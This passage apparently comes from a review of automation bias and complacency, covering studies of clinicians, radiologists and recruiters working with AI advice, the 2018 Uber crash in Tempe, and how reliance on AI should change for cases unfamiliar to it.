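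In this account, attention means taking in what one sees as well as looking at it. Some people look at evidence that contradicts the system's advice and follow the advice anyway, because they don't take in what they see. The physician could look at the growth plate for several seconds and still not register what it is. For this reason, Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same process. A hospital therefore can tell from its viewing logs that a doctor opened an image, but not whether she examined it.

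The review found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. Experts are more likely than novices to catch an error when they check, but their skill doesn't help with cases they don't check. They may also have more other work, which makes it harder to spare time for each check.

How much people check a system also depends on how much it does for them. Researchers call this the *degree of automation*, and it rises as a system moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A wrist tool that draws a box on an X-ray is analysing the image. One that wrote "apply a cast" would be choosing the treatment, and one that booked the patient into the plaster room would be carrying it out.

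Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the system worked. When it failed, people with more automation coped worse and understood less of what was going on. The harm was most likely where a system went from analysing information to choosing an action. A hospital that upgraded its tool from highlighting findings to recommending treatment might therefore see better results on routine cases and worse ones when the tool failed on an unfamiliar patient, such as a child.

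Researchers dispute whether this holds outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such experiments can predict performance in a complex workplace, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. They would rather derive design principles from studies of the workplaces themselves. An emergency department, with its interruptions, colleagues and repeat visits, is closer to their complex systems than to a screen with four gauges. Their objection is a reason to be less sure how large the effect is in a given hospital, or whether it occurs there at all. It is a weaker reason to doubt that attention given to one task is unavailable for another.

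### How much checking is enough

Moray and Inagaki, in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), objected that a missed failure does not show that anyone was complacent. An overseer with several things to watch can't look at all of them all the time, so even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some failures. Researchers can call her complacent only if they work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often.

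The table of checking policies supports this. The physician who checks only the 20 unfamiliar cases has the best policy of the three, but she still does not catch about 20 of the tool's 24 errors, so judging her by those errors would be a mistake. The 33% detection rate in the gauge experiment is open to the same doubt, because people who were told to put two other tasks first may have been right to neglect the gauges.

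One reply has been to calculate the best schedule for checking. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation of this type and applied the result to data from an earlier experiment. The findings partly support the objection. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The model also implied that people should look equally often however reliable the automation is. The checking rule implies the opposite, so whether a person is judged complacent depends a good deal on which penalties the researchers count.

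Other researchers replied by measuring what people looked at instead of what they missed. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had participants manage a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis and recorded which ones participants opened. Participants generally opened too few to confirm the aid's answer, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened fewer than those who caught the error. This is much better evidence than a count of misses, but it doesn't fully meet the objection, since confirming every diagnosis completely might take more effort than it is worth.

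Moray and Inagaki were right that misses alone are weak evidence of complacency, which is why complacency should be judged against the system's real error rate. By that standard, a physician can be complacent even when she acts sensibly on what she believes. Suppose she skips a check because she believes the error rate is 2%, but the true rate for this patient is 20%. Telling her to be more careful would not address the cause, which is her mistaken belief about the case.

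Dekker and Hollnagel raised a different objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), arguing that "complacency" names the behavior without explaining it. An investigator observes that an operator failed to monitor a system, attributes the failure to complacency, and then cites the same failure as evidence of complacency. This reasoning is circular, so no observation could prove it wrong.

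Defenders of the concept of complacency reply that research on it makes predictions that could have failed. If the word only meant "missed something", nobody could have predicted that people would miss more faults when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied, or that this difference would disappear when they had only one task. Measures of where people look also provide evidence of reduced checking that doesn't depend on the errors. This reply works well for experiments but less well for accident reports, because an investigator usually has one event, knows how it ended, and has no comparison group.

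### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people check less when they believe a system is accurate, a better system could in principle lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* makes this argument with the example of a recruiter who has to accept or reject a candidate. A right decision is worth 1 to her. She can follow the AI's recommendation, or give up C, between 0 and ½, to find out the right answer for certain. She checks if her chance of being wrong by following the AI is greater than C. This is the same checking rule as before, with a loss of 1 and a check that always catches the error.

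Suppose C is 0.05. If the AI is wrong about one candidate in ten and the recruiter can't tell which, she checks them all and makes no mistakes. If the AI is wrong about only 4%, she checks none of them and makes four mistakes in every hundred decisions. She is slightly better off, because she loses an average of 0.04 per candidate to mistakes instead of 0.05 to the effort of checking. Her employer is worse off, because it bears the mistakes but not the effort.

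In Dell'Acqua's full model, the AI's confidence varies across candidates, so the recruiter checks only the doubtful ones. Final accuracy is perfect if the AI is useless, because she checks every candidate, and also if the AI never errs, but it is lower in between. The model assumes that effort always reveals the truth, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is unrealistic.

He then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired at their usual rates. Each assessed 44 applicants for a software job, judging them only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people whose maths had been tested in an international survey, so every decision had a right answer, and recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI, one that was right about 75% of applicants, one that was right about 85%, or one that was practically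 always right. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy and, for the two less accurate AIs, that the mistakes were on close calls. Recruiters learned the right answers for the first 12 applications but not for the other 32, and the results come from those 32.

| | No AI | AI right on 75% | AI right on 85% | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Made the right decision | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
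| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

(These figures add the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one, and exclude 19 people who failed an attention check.)

Recruiters who knew that their AI was weaker spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI, a difference far larger than chance would explain. They did not open significantly more sections of the application, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking about much the same information. Since Dell'Acqua told recruiters how accurate their AI was, this is fairly direct evidence that a belief about accuracy changes how much effort people put in.

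The effect on decisions is much weaker. Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did better with the worse AI, but the gap in correct decisions is one percentage point, and a gap that large would appear about half the time if there were no real difference. On a ten-point scale that also included recruiters' confidence, the group with the worse AI scored 0.2 points higher, a borderline statistically significant difference.

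Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those working alone, while the weaker AI made people slow down. This also complicates the idea that the better AI made recruiters less attentive. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85% AI would have been right about 85% of the time, but the actual recruiters were right about 74% of the time. On balance, they would have made better decisions by checking less, because people who are right 72% of the time unaided have only a modest chance of correcting an AI that is right 85% of the time.

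More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit from the weaker AI. They gained less from the perfect AI, apparently because they overruled it more. This fits the idea that experts rely more on their own judgement, whether or not the AI needs correcting, though the subgroups are small.

The experiment shows that improving an AI may not improve the decisions people make with it, but an employer would be rash to buy a worse system because of this result. The experiment doesn't show what recruiters would have done with an AI that made its errors on an unfamiliar type of applicant and whose stated accuracy was an average over all applicants.

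### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board described what went wrong in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

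The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then switched between that and other categories, including "bicycle" and an unknown object. At each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited another second. Uber had added this delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system was driving.

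The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But a television programme was streaming on the operator's phone, and she spent roughly a third of the trip looking down. She looked down again several seconds before the car struck Herzberg and looked up about a second before impact. The Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate oversight of its operators as one of the contributing factors.

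Under the checking rule, the operator should have watched the road continuously. The chance that the system would fail in any given second was tiny, but a failure could kill someone, and watching was her whole job, so it displaced no other work. She may have weighed this differently, because her earlier trips had given her little reason to expect a failure and watching a road for hours when nothing happens is tiring. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of employees in each car from two to one, so no colleague was there to notice the phone. The company could have reviewed video of its operators but seldom did.

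The Board's report calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Dekker and Hollnagel warned about this sort of statement, and the phrase adds little to the facts about the phone, the empty seat and the unwatched video. One crash also cannot establish that automation caused her inattention, since people look at phones in ordinary cars too. Studies that compare groups of drivers are more useful. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of such studies, found that drivers who took up other tasks were less aware of traffic with either kind of automation than when they drove manually. The review also points out that drivers using adaptive cruise control, which only keeps the car's speed and distance, still have to watch the road, whereas drivers of highly automated cars are free to look elsewhere.

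Developers of driving systems specify the conditions a system is meant to work in, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. Engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*. They play much the same role as a training distribution, since both cover the conditions in which developers have evidence that a system works. A driver whose car has kept its lane perfectly on a thousand miles of motorway still knows almost nothing about how well it will keep its lane on a farm track.

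Declared conditions are easier for an overseer to use than a training distribution, because someone chose them and wrote them down in terms that a driver can check by looking through the windscreen. A training distribution is a property of a dataset, and often nobody has described it in terms that an overseer could check so easily.

But declared conditions are broad, and unfamiliar cases can occur within them. Uber had approved the Tempe route for testing, and its cars drove it after dark. An operator who checked the road, the hour and the weather that night would have found nothing unusual. The unfamiliar element was a woman walking where the software was not designed to account for pedestrians, and the operator would have needed to watch the road to see her.

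## What clinicians do when the AI's advice is wrong

Physicians who read a case closely and have been taught what AI gets wrong should be less likely to miss an error than the operator in Tempe, who missed the failure because she was looking down. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 44 such physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output.

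Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. The researchers divided the physicians at random into two groups of 22. The control group could see GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the advice, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

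Three physicians then marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The main score was a percentage combining the accuracy of the list of possible diagnoses, the choice of evidence for and against them, and the quality of the proposed next steps. A participant could therefore lose marks without naming the wrong disease. The control group averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the control group and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

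Those averages include the three vignettes for which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. The gap was probably wider among physicians who read the advice, because anyone who didn't open it couldn't be misled by it.

The course evidently didn't fully protect these physicians from the AI's wrong advice. But every participant had taken it, as Sánchez points out, so the trial can't show whether physicians would have done worse without it.

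A planted error also differs from a natural failure on an unfamiliar case. Qazi and colleagues chose which vignettes would carry wrong advice, so the type of patient gave no clue that the advice would be worse. When the wrist tool fails on a child, the patient's age is a clue for anyone who knows to use it. But a patient unlike the AI's training data may also be unlike the physician's previous patients, so she has less knowledge to check the advice against. The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead trained physicians, but their error rate on unfamiliar cases could be higher or lower than in the trial.

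### Wrong advice from a machine or from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in response to the trial that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A physician who read the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might have done just as badly. In that case, the trial would have measured the effect of misinformation in general rather than an effect specific to AI.

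To separate these explanations, researchers would need more than two groups. The table gives invented scores for one set of vignettes under four conditions.

| What the physician sees | Average score |
|---|---|
| Correct advice | 85 |
| No advice | 76 |
| Wrong advice, presented as a colleague's | 66 |
| Wrong advice, presented as an AI's | 62 |

A trial with only the first and last conditions would find a gap of 23 points. Nine of those points come from help that the last group never received, and ten come from the harm that wrong advice does even when a colleague gives it. Only the remaining four come from a bias specific to automation. Comparing the last two rows isolates this bias because only the label on the advice differs.

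In 2021, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. According to Sánchez, the advice lowered diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. This supports the critics, although physicians' opinions of AI may have changed since then.

Losing the AI's help is unlikely to explain the whole gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below their baseline.

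Whether the physician would have believed a colleague just as readily makes no difference to the patient, but it matters for the remedy. If physicians give too much weight to advice from anyone, teaching them about language models addresses only part of the problem. The critics' point also doesn't rule out automation bias, since a physician can give too much weight to advice from both machines and colleagues.

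### Radiologists and planted suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues had reported larger effects in 2023, in *Automation bias in mammography*. In Sánchez's account of the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the category, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

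| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still misrated more than half of the mammograms. Like the Pakistani trial, the study did not measure accuracy without suggestions, so part of each drop may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion rather than from being misled by a wrong one.

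Sánchez notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Radiologists who keep seeing odd suggestions may grow suspicious, so each error could be more likely to mislead them if errors were rarer. But rarer errors also do less damage overall. If the inexperienced radiologists' rates held for a tool that was wrong on 4% of mammograms, they would rate about 77% of all mammograms correctly, only about two points below their accuracy with a tool that never erred. A department that tracked overall accuracy would hardly notice the difference, even though its radiologists were missing four in five of the tool's mistakes.

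Pesapane and colleagues found smaller effects when they manipulated AI advice to radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that readers who saw the advice first followed it in 65 of 180 manipulated cases, or 36%. In another 180 cases they read the image before seeing the advice, and in 61 of these they changed a correct first reading to match the wrong recommendation. Neither Qazi's team nor Dratsch's could observe readers abandoning a right answer they had already given. Experience again gave partial protection. When the advice came first, the least experienced readers followed it in 41.7% of the manipulated cases, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced.

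Someone might also plant errors in AI advice outside a laboratory. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint in which physicians often made harmful choices when given advice designed to favour those choices, and seldom noticed the manipulation.

### An AI's own mistakes

A few researchers have used errors that the AI made on its own. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ADIS, a program that underlines sentences in a child's records that match the official diagnostic criteria for autism. It then counts the matches and suggests whether the child meets the criteria. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of whom had completed their medical training, each reviewed four real cases, two with ADIS and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. The researchers deliberately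 included two cases that ADIS had got wrong.

| Clinicians | Right decisions when ADIS was right | Right decisions when ADIS was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Training completed | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

The trainees made the wrong decision every time ADIS did, but there were only four such decisions, and a group that would be right 60% of the time in the long run could still get all four wrong by chance. The difference in pattern between the two groups is statistically significant, but it is based on ten decisions about two children. Over all cases, the clinicians were right 57% of the time with ADIS and 67% without it, a difference that could also be due to chance. They were about equally confident whether ADIS was right or wrong.

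In one of the two cases, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. ADIS suggested that the child did not. Four of the six clinicians who saw that suggestion made the wrong decision, as did three of the six who reviewed the case without ADIS, even though both groups had been given the diagnosis.

These were natural errors, so the study is more relevant to the wrist tool than its size suggests. But the errors may not have been on unfamiliar cases, because the researchers took the children from the program's test set and didn't measure how much any of them differed from the training data.

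Evidence from working clinics is even scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, checked whether physicians who received a chatbot's assessment copied it into their notes. A classifier did barely better than chance at telling their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot. This is some reassurance that physicians don't simply adopt a chatbot's assessments when they see real patients. But the comparison pooled all the notes, so it can't show what physicians did with the assessments that were wrong.

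### When the AI finds nothing

In most of these experiments the AI gave a wrong answer, which a physician could notice and question. When an AI misses a cancer, it gives no prompt for the physician to question. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (full results published in July 2026), studied this with ten readers from the English breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. On the cancers that the AI missed, Sánchez reports, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

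Unlike the trials of wrong suggestions, this comparison includes an unaided baseline, so the loss of helpful advice can't explain the drop. The readers did worse than they would have done with no AI. But there were only ten of them, and the researchers included far more AI errors in the set than a screening clinic would see.

The readers coped better with false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that they maintained good specificity, meaning they seldom mistook healthy tissue for cancer because the AI had marked it. A prompt sends the reader to one spot, which she can inspect in seconds, but without one she has to search the entire image to check whether the AI is right.

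The eye tracker showed a change in search only when the AI was wrong, even though a reader can't tell a mistaken blank screen from a correct one. This is probably because an unaided reader's eyes would have lingered on the tumour. If a blank screen makes people move on sooner, the effect is clearest on images that contain a tumour.

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the name "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is well. They offer it as a hypothesis, with a thought experiment about an AI that detects 95% of lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The absence of an alert is evidence, however, and a radiologist would be wrong to ignore it. Suppose 1% of patients have a nodule and the AI wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. After a blank result, the chance of a nodule is

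0.01 × 0.05 / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.06%

or about 1 in 1,800. Now suppose that on an unfamiliar group of patients the AI detects only 60% of nodules. The chance after a blank result becomes

0.01 × 0.40 / (0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.45%

or about 1 in 220. The same blank screen leaves eight times the risk. A radiologist who has learned from familiar patients how much reassurance to take from it will take too much from it here.

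A low risk score can mislead in the same way. Sánchez notes that in the Michigan test, Epic's first sepsis model caught 33% of sepsis cases and gave no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis. So when there was no alert, a nurse should have lowered their estimate of the patient's odds of sepsis by only about a fifth (0.67/0.83 ≈ 0.81). Karraz and Shahin suggest that a low score might lead staff to recheck vital signs less often, but they have no data on this.

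They also point out that errors are hard to trace when the AI fails to flag a problem. If a physician follows a wrong recommendation, the record contains that recommendation. If she misses a tumour that the AI also missed, the incident report describes a clinician's oversight and may not mention the AI. But they go too far in claiming that no safeguard can work when the AI makes no recommendation. A hospital could have radiologists record their own reading of every image before they see the AI's result, whether or not it flags anything.

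The best evidence that omission errors don't cancel out the benefits of AI comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish screening programme to AI-supported or standard reading. If radiologists had relied too heavily on the AI when it flagged nothing, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds. Sánchez reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, though the confidence interval for the ratio (0.65 to 1.18) leaves a modest increase possible. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without.

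*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a smaller study of 12 breast radiologists using an approved AI system, supports the same conclusion. According to *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, the study found no significant change in how often the radiologists failed to look at a cancer, failed to recognise it or dismissed it.

MASAI and the eye-tracking study are compatible. Radiologists may miss more of the cancers that the AI misses and still find more cancers in total, because the AI points out others they would have overlooked. This benefits the average woman in a national programme, but it may leave a woman worse off if her mammogram is unlike the AI's training data. MASAI's averages don't show how such women fared.

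### Discounting advice that is right

Radiologists can also underuse AI. Agarwal, Moehring and co-authors gave more than 225 radiologists predictions from a system trained on roughly a quarter of a million chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, so most of them would have improved by copying it, but on average, seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy (Moehring, interviewed in Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*).

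The radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's. This made them more accurate when the AI was confident, particularly that a patient did not have a condition, and less accurate when it was uncertain. Moehring attributes this to two mistakes that partly offset each other.

He calls one of them *AI neglect*, which means acting as though the AI were less accurate than it is. Suppose 1 in 10 patients has pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees no evidence either way, but the AI has found something that is 20 times as common in patients without pneumonia as in patients with it. The odds should fall to 1 to 180, a chance of about 0.6%. If she gives the finding only half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale, she divides the odds by about 4.5 (the square root of 20) and arrives at 1 to 40, or 2.4%. That is still much closer to the right answer than 10%, so a confident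 AI can help even someone who underrates it.

The other mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the radiologist sees a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The odds of pneumonia rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a 25% chance. The AI also reports 25%. If it detected only the same shadow, its report adds no new evidence, and her estimate should stay at 25%. If she treats the report as separate evidence, she triples the odds again and reaches 50%. An uncertain AI can therefore make her less accurate even when its own estimate is sound.

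Moehring and his colleagues also studied fact-checkers, who made a different mistake. Given an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, the fact-checkers sometimes overrode it even when it was 95%. The researchers attributed most of this to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information. The radiologists undervalued the AI's reading but judged the value of their own about right, perhaps because they had spent years learning how far to trust their own eyes.

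These results are compatible with the mammography experiments, in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions most of the time, because a person can give an AI too little weight on average and still give it too much when it is wrong. In Guo and colleagues' terms, such a person has a discrimination loss as well as a reliance loss. The experiments also differ in what they could reveal. Planting errors in a third of the advice mostly reveals over-reliance, while testing an accurate system as it stands gives researchers many more chances to see people fail to use good advice.

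Physicians with a language model may face a similar problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 to half of 50 physicians working through complex vignettes. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test these explanations. Later results are mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites another randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work suggesting larger gains when physicians have had AI training.

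### Whether physicians make a strong system worse

If an AI scores 92% alone and 76% when a physician uses it, one could conclude that the physician should step aside. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel et al., 2026), published in JAMA in August, makes that case. Its four authors include the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once an AI is consistently better than people, they write, having people correct it is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

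Besides the GPT-4 result, epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with people and AI. Working together improved results when the people were better than the AI and made them worse when the AI was better. The article also cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for internists on some of the same cases. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment 90% of the time, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. The article makes an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

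John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, rejected the conclusion. He objected that some of the studies were simulations, not the blinded trials that are standard in medicine, and that some contradicted the article's own claims, according to 凤凰网's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying a *Wired* article. He also cited a February 2026 article which found that most patients struggle to get the medical advice they need from a chatbot. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports his argument that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and also needs human judgement and intuition. He told Axios, for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), that "physicians have to be in the loop".

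Whyte is right about the simulations, since nearly all the data come from vignettes and simulated tasks, according to the epocrates summary, and in these someone has already selected the facts and written them down. His point about patients and chatbots is a good reason to keep a person involved in gathering those facts. It is a weaker answer to the claim that physicians spoil correct conclusions once the facts have been gathered. To rebut that claim, a critic would need trials in which physicians' corrections improved the decisions of a strong AI.

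Both sides also have interests at stake. One of the four authors runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The AMA represents the physicians whose work is in question. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, the oncologist Vinay Prasad finds it plausible that physicians' overrides could worsen outcomes, but he sees little use in arguing about forecasts.

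Emanuel and colleagues set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But their own evidence includes GPT-4 and o3, which are also out of date. Newer models are probably more accurate, which would strengthen the argument about averages.

An average can hide the cases where a physician is most needed. Suppose a physician reviews every answer from the hypothetical wrist tool and overrules half of the wrong ones and one in ten of the right ones.

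| Patients | Right with the tool alone | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Right after her review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 adults | 912 | 19 | 91 | 840 |
| 50 children | 30 | 10 | 3 | 37 |

Her review lowers the total number of right answers from 942 to 877, as Emanuel and colleagues would predict. On the children, it raises the number from 30 to 37. She is no more skilful or attentive with them, but the tool is wrong more often, so she has proportionally more errors to correct and fewer right answers to overrule. She would break even if she overruled about 2% of the tool's right answers on adults, or a third of them on children.

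A hospital that looked only at the total would take her off the job, and the children would be worse off. Having her review only the children would avoid this, but she would have to recognise which patients are unfamiliar to the tool and overrule it for them at least as readily as for other patients. The experiments that Emanuel and colleagues cite don't show whether physicians can do either, because they average results over cases without sorting them by how familiar they were to the AI.

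## Whether people rely less on AI when a case is unfamiliar to it

To test whether people recognise the cases an AI handles badly, researchers have to give the same people cases that are familiar to the AI and cases that are not, then compare how they use the AI on each. If people's reliance is calibrated, it should fall with the AI's accuracy on the unfamiliar cases. Few experiments have made this comparison. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, wrote that researchers had rarely examined the question and cited two exceptions, by Liu and colleagues and by Chiang and Yin. These two studies seem to contradict each other.

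### How far reliance should fall

The easiest thing to measure is how often people agree with the AI, but they can agree with it less often on cases unfamiliar to it even if they rely on it just as much. A physician who never sees a tool's output will still give the same answer as the tool on many X-rays, because both are often right. Their answers will usually match less often on X-rays where the tool does worse.

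To measure reliance, a researcher therefore needs her answers both with and without the tool. For one kind of case, let A₀ be the share of cases on which her answer matches the tool's when she can't see it, and A₁ the share when she can. Her reliance is

r = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The denominator is the share of cases on which the two would have disagreed, so r is the proportion of those disagreements in which seeing the tool's answer wins her over. (This assumes that she never drops an answer because the tool agrees with it.) It is one way to estimate what Guo and colleagues call the reliance level. She relies less on the tool for unfamiliar cases if

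r(familiar) − r(unfamiliar) > 0

Suppose the wrist tool is right on 96% of adults and 60% of children, while a physician working without it is right on 80% of each group. Their errors are independent. When her answer differs from the tool's, she accepts the tool's answer half the time, whether the patient is an adult or a child.

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when she can't see the tool's answer (A₀) | 78% | 56% |
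| Agreement when she can see it (A₁) | 89% | 78% |
| Reliance (r) | 50% | 50% |
| Tool is right when the two disagree | 86% | 27% |

She relies on the tool equally for adults and children, so the 11-point drop in her agreement with it from adults to children isn't a sign of caution. Based on the last row, she should side with the tool on every adult and with herself on every child, so her reliance should fall from 100% to zero.

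People's reliance on AI should not always fall when a case is unfamiliar to it, because the case may be harder for the person too. A physician might be right on 90% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, while an AI tool is right on 95% and 80%. If their errors are independent, the tool is right in 68% of their disagreements on familiar cases and 73% on unfamiliar ones. The physician has slightly more reason to follow the tool on unfamiliar cases, even though it is less accurate on them, because her own accuracy drops further.

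### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

Liu and colleagues created unfamiliar cases by keeping part of each dataset out of the model's training. Two of the three datasets describe US defendants. In ICPSR, the task is to predict whether a defendant released before trial will be rearrested or miss a court date, and in COMPAS it is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The third, BIOS, contains online biographies, and the task is to identify each person as a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

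The researchers looked for an attribute that would make sense to people and affect the model's accuracy. They rejected gender because splitting ICPSR by gender changed accuracy by only about one percentage point. They chose age for the defendants and length for the biographies. They trained the models only on defendants aged at least 25 (ICPSR) or 26 (COMPAS), and on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were the unfamiliar cases. The researchers chose the cut-offs that produced the largest drops in accuracy, so an arbitrary split would probably have reduced accuracy less.

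The next table compares the models with people who worked without AI. Guessing would be right half the time in the two recidivism tasks.

| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

For each task, the researchers recruited 1,296 online workers and divided them into six groups. After a few training examples, each worker judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Three groups saw the model's prediction for each case, with the features or words behind it highlighted in colour. Two groups saw predictions only during training, and the last group never saw any. The display did not mark which cases were unfamiliar, though participants could see a defendant's age or the length of a biography.

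In the recidivism tasks, people agreed with the model roughly 10 percentage points less often on the younger defendants. They also accepted fewer of its wrong predictions about these defendants, in every ICPSR group and in three of the six COMPAS groups. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people seem to recognise that the AI is more likely to be wrong on unfamiliar cases.

Results from the groups without predictions on screen cast doubt on that reading. In ICPSR, agreement fell significantly in all six groups, including the one that never saw the AI. In COMPAS, it fell significantly in all three groups that judged without predictions but in only one of the three that had them. Participants couldn't have been wary of advice they hadn't seen, so much of the drop must come from people and the model judging younger defendants differently. Reliance may still have fallen a little. If,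 for example, agreement fell from 70% to 60% without predictions and from 80% to 70% with them, r would fall from 33% to 25%. That would be a small drop in reliance, given that the model's accuracy on younger defendants was close to chance.

The evidence is clearer that people followed the model when it was wrong. On the unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, groups that saw the model's predictions generally gave the same wrong answer as the model more often than groups that didn't. This comparison does isolate the effect of the advice, because the difference between the groups was whether they saw the predictions.

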